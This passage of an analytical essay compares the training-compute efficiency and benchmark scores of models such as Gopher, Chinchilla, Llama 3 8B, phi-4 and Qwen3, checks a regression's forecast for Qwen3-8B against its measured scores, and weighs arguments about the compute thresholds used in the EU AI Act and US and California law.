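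The scores also come from different testers. DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft tested their own models in the table, except that the Llama 3 8B score comes from Li and colleagues' *DataComp-LM*. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 68.4% in Meta's tests and 66.5% in Microsoft's, so a 2-point gap between scores from different testers may not reflect a difference in capability. (Meta's figure of 69.4% is for the later Llama 3.1 8B.) The Qwen score is the most doubtful. It comes from *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which also reports 96.8% on MMLU for another Qwen model. That is 5 points more than o3 scored, and it is hard to believe because some of the exam's questions are faulty.

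Even so, the models range from 60% to about 87% at roughly the same compute. The steps explain some of these gaps better than others.

Step 3 accounts for most of the 7.6 points between Gopher and Chinchilla, with some help from Chinchilla's better optimiser.

Chinchilla and Llama 2 70B are the same size, have similar splits of compute between parameters and training data, and score nearly the same on MMLU. But Llama 2 70B came out 16 months later. If efficiency had improved threefold each year, it would have been more than 4 times as efficient, yet it scored only 1.3 points higher, with more compute. Yearly rates describe the field as a whole, and a particular developer's model can easily fall short of them.

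Llama 3 8B is a harder case. Step 3 puts it below Gopher, but even the base version scored 6 points higher. The improvement must come from better methods and better text (steps 4 and 5), but no experiment shows how much each contributed.

Phi-4 leads the tuned version of Llama 3 8B by 16 points, based on Meta's score. Phi-4's less extreme split of compute between model size and training data has the same effect as doubling compute. Step 5 and post-training must account for most of the remaining gap.

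The regression explains less than half of the MMLU-Pro gap between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 2 70B. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 74.1%, or 71.2% after correction for guessing, and Llama 2 70B's corrected score is 30.2%, a gap of 1.74 in log-odds. In the regression, Qwen's slightly lower compute subtracts 0.09 from the gap, shared progress adds 0.69, and the difference between the developers adds 0.13. That leaves 1.01, which the regression can only attribute to the individual model. Post-training is one plausible source. Another is that 6ND counts only the 3 billion parameters used for each token, while the model can store what it learns in all 30 billion.

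Comparing models under one protocol avoids the problem of different testers. *Encyclo-K* (2025) builds new questions from a stock of knowledge statements, so a model can't have memorised the questions. It includes two small Alibaba models with almost equal training compute, Qwen2.5-7B with about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Qwen3-4B with about 8.6 × 10²³ (again assuming 36 trillion tokens). Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% and Qwen3-4B scored 23.6%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 19.4%, despite having about seven times as much compute as either.

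The test is too hard to separate models at this level, so these scores don't reliably show dramatic progress at fixed compute. Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model, scored 18.3%, while the best models scored about 62%. Qwen3-4B's lead is probably real, but the near-tie between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't show that they are equally capable.

### A test of the procedure: Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B is a dense model that Alibaba released in April 2025, just after the regression's data end. The procedure gives this prediction for its MMLU-Pro score:

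1. N is 8 billion. D is 36 trillion, assuming the same text as for Qwen3-32B. Neither figure is likely to be far off.
2. 6ND is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. The model has 4,500 tokens per parameter. A well-split model would need 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the same predicted loss, so the long training costs a factor of 10. For Llama 3 8B, which is more typical of the models in the data, the factor was 5.5. The excess is a factor of 1.9, which subtracts 0.22 from the log-odds.
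4. With Alibaba's developer term of 0.67, the regression gives −0.62. The release came about half a year after the middle of the last period. At a factor of 6 a year, that is worth 2.4 times the compute and adds 0.31. The total is −0.53.
5. Alibaba has much larger models in the same family, including one with 235 billion parameters, so a teacher was available. This is a reason to expect a score in the upper half of the range, but there is no good way to calculate how far up.
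6. The ability is answering academic multiple-choice questions. The prediction doesn't extend to programming or factual recall.
7. The central estimate is 43%, with a range of 31% to 57%.

A cruder method is to compare the model with its neighbours in the table. Qwen3-8B's well-split equivalent of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP falls between those of Llama 3 8B and phi-4. If the tuned versions of those two models are the right comparison, Qwen3-8B should score between about 68% and 85% on MMLU.

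The measured scores, again from *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, are 66.1% on MMLU-Pro and 82.4% on MMLU. The comparison with neighbours was right, although a range that wide is not hard to hit. The regression was wrong by a wide margin. Qwen3-8B did as well as the procedure would predict for a model with about 20 times its compute. The same steps give a range of 37% to 65% for Qwen3-14B, which scored 70.5%. (This is hardly independent evidence, since the two models share a developer, training text and tester.)

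One likely cause is selection. The regression describes 809 models, most of them obscure, while people tend to ask about models known for being good. The same pattern appears in the published coefficients for the five models that Mertens and colleagues single out as the best, or as the smallest to pass a given score. Four of them, Llama 2 70B, DeepSeek V3, Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B, scored 0.6 to 0.9 higher in log-odds than the formula predicts for their compute, date and developer. The fifth, GPT-4.5, scored lower than predicted.

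Adding 0.7 for a well-known model would move the range for Qwen3-8B to between 45% and 72%, which includes the real score. That correction was made in hindsight and needs testing on other developers' models before anyone relies on it.

Qwen3-8B may also have benefited from reasoning at length before answering, an advantage the regression excludes. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* lists the Qwen3 models' reasoning and ordinary modes as separate entries. If the tested version reasoned first, part of its score comes from compute used at inference. The formula also assumes no shared progress between mid-2024 and March 2025, and the allowance for later progress, half a year at a factor of 6, may be too small.

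For a small model of this period, it is better to start from a well-documented neighbour with a similar date and kind of training, and to use the regression only to judge how wide the range should be.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators face the same problem with less information, because they must choose a compute figure before the models exist. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶.

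In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They concede that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore argue that crossing a threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the test results should determine which safety measures a developer needs.

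The main advantage of compute in their account is that developers plan large runs in detail and can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. That is early enough to protect the model against theft while it trains. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. And developers can deliberately do badly on a capability test, but if they cut compute without improving their methods, the model gets worse.

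A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a rather optimistic price for renting chips.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that thresholds of this kind are likely to fail. She points out that no government has justified the number it chose, and that small models increasingly beat large ones. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, though training on test questions may account for some of that gain.

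That example is weaker than it looks, because the laws are based on compute, not parameters. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute, because it was trained on fewer tokens (3.5 trillion). The models in the table are a better test of her argument because their compute is nearly equal.

### Missed models

All six models in the table are below both thresholds, by a factor of 12 to 20 for the EU's and 120 to 200 for California's. But phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B have MMLU scores close to the 88.1% that Microsoft measured for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4, was one of the few models that Heim and Koessler listed in 2024 as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. At least on exam questions, a developer can now use less than a tenth of the compute to match the models that the EU's threshold originally covered, which supports Hooker's argument.

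These small models don't necessarily belong under the rules, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which have since improved. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, trails o3 by 27 points on GPQA. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, acknowledges that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but notes that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a compute threshold will catch them. Models that reach the same level with less compute a year or two later will still fall below the threshold.

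Compute spent after training makes a compute threshold more likely to miss capable models. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best are worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. At 20 times, phi-4 would perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but at 5 times it would still be well below. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make compute thresholds unworkable, because a threshold that counted the compute used to run a model would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. But the gains can level off, and a GPT-4-level model might not use 100,000 times its normal compute effectively.

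Heim and Koessler expect such techniques to help large models at least as much as small ones, and so expect the ranking of models to stay roughly the same. A threshold meant to identify the most capable models would then still work. A stable ranking wouldn't help if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as giving useful advice on making a weapon.

### Needlessly caught models

The matched models provide less evidence about the opposite error, in which a weak model exceeds a threshold, because none of them is above one. If a developer split 10²⁵ FLOP between model size and training data as badly as DeepMind did for Gopher, its model would fall under the EU's rules but be weaker than one a competitor could train with half the compute.

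Hooker gives two examples. Models that serve many languages need more compute for each added language, so they reach a compute threshold sooner without being better in any single language. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute but did not appear to pose a new kind of risk.

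The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them could be ordinary products by then.

The 41-fold spread in efficiency roughly indicates the compute range where both errors will be common. To match a typical model trained at the EU's threshold, an efficient model (90th percentile) needs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while an inefficient one (10th percentile) needs about 6.4 × 10²⁵. Between those figures, compute is a poor guide to whether a model is more or less capable than that typical model. The largest training runs, such as Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are far above this range.

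Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Better methods now achieve the same result with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would also cover more start-ups and academic groups. Hooker would instead tie the threshold to a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also discuss thresholds that move automatically, and agree that other measures should be used at a later stage.

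Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to test it and report on it, and under the AI Act can then argue that it poses no systemic risk. A dangerous model below the threshold may not get those tests. The European Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users, but first has to learn that the model is unusually capable. It can't learn this from compute alone, because models with similar compute, such as Gopher (5.0 × 10²³ FLOP) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (6.5 × 10²³ FLOP), can have very different capabilities.
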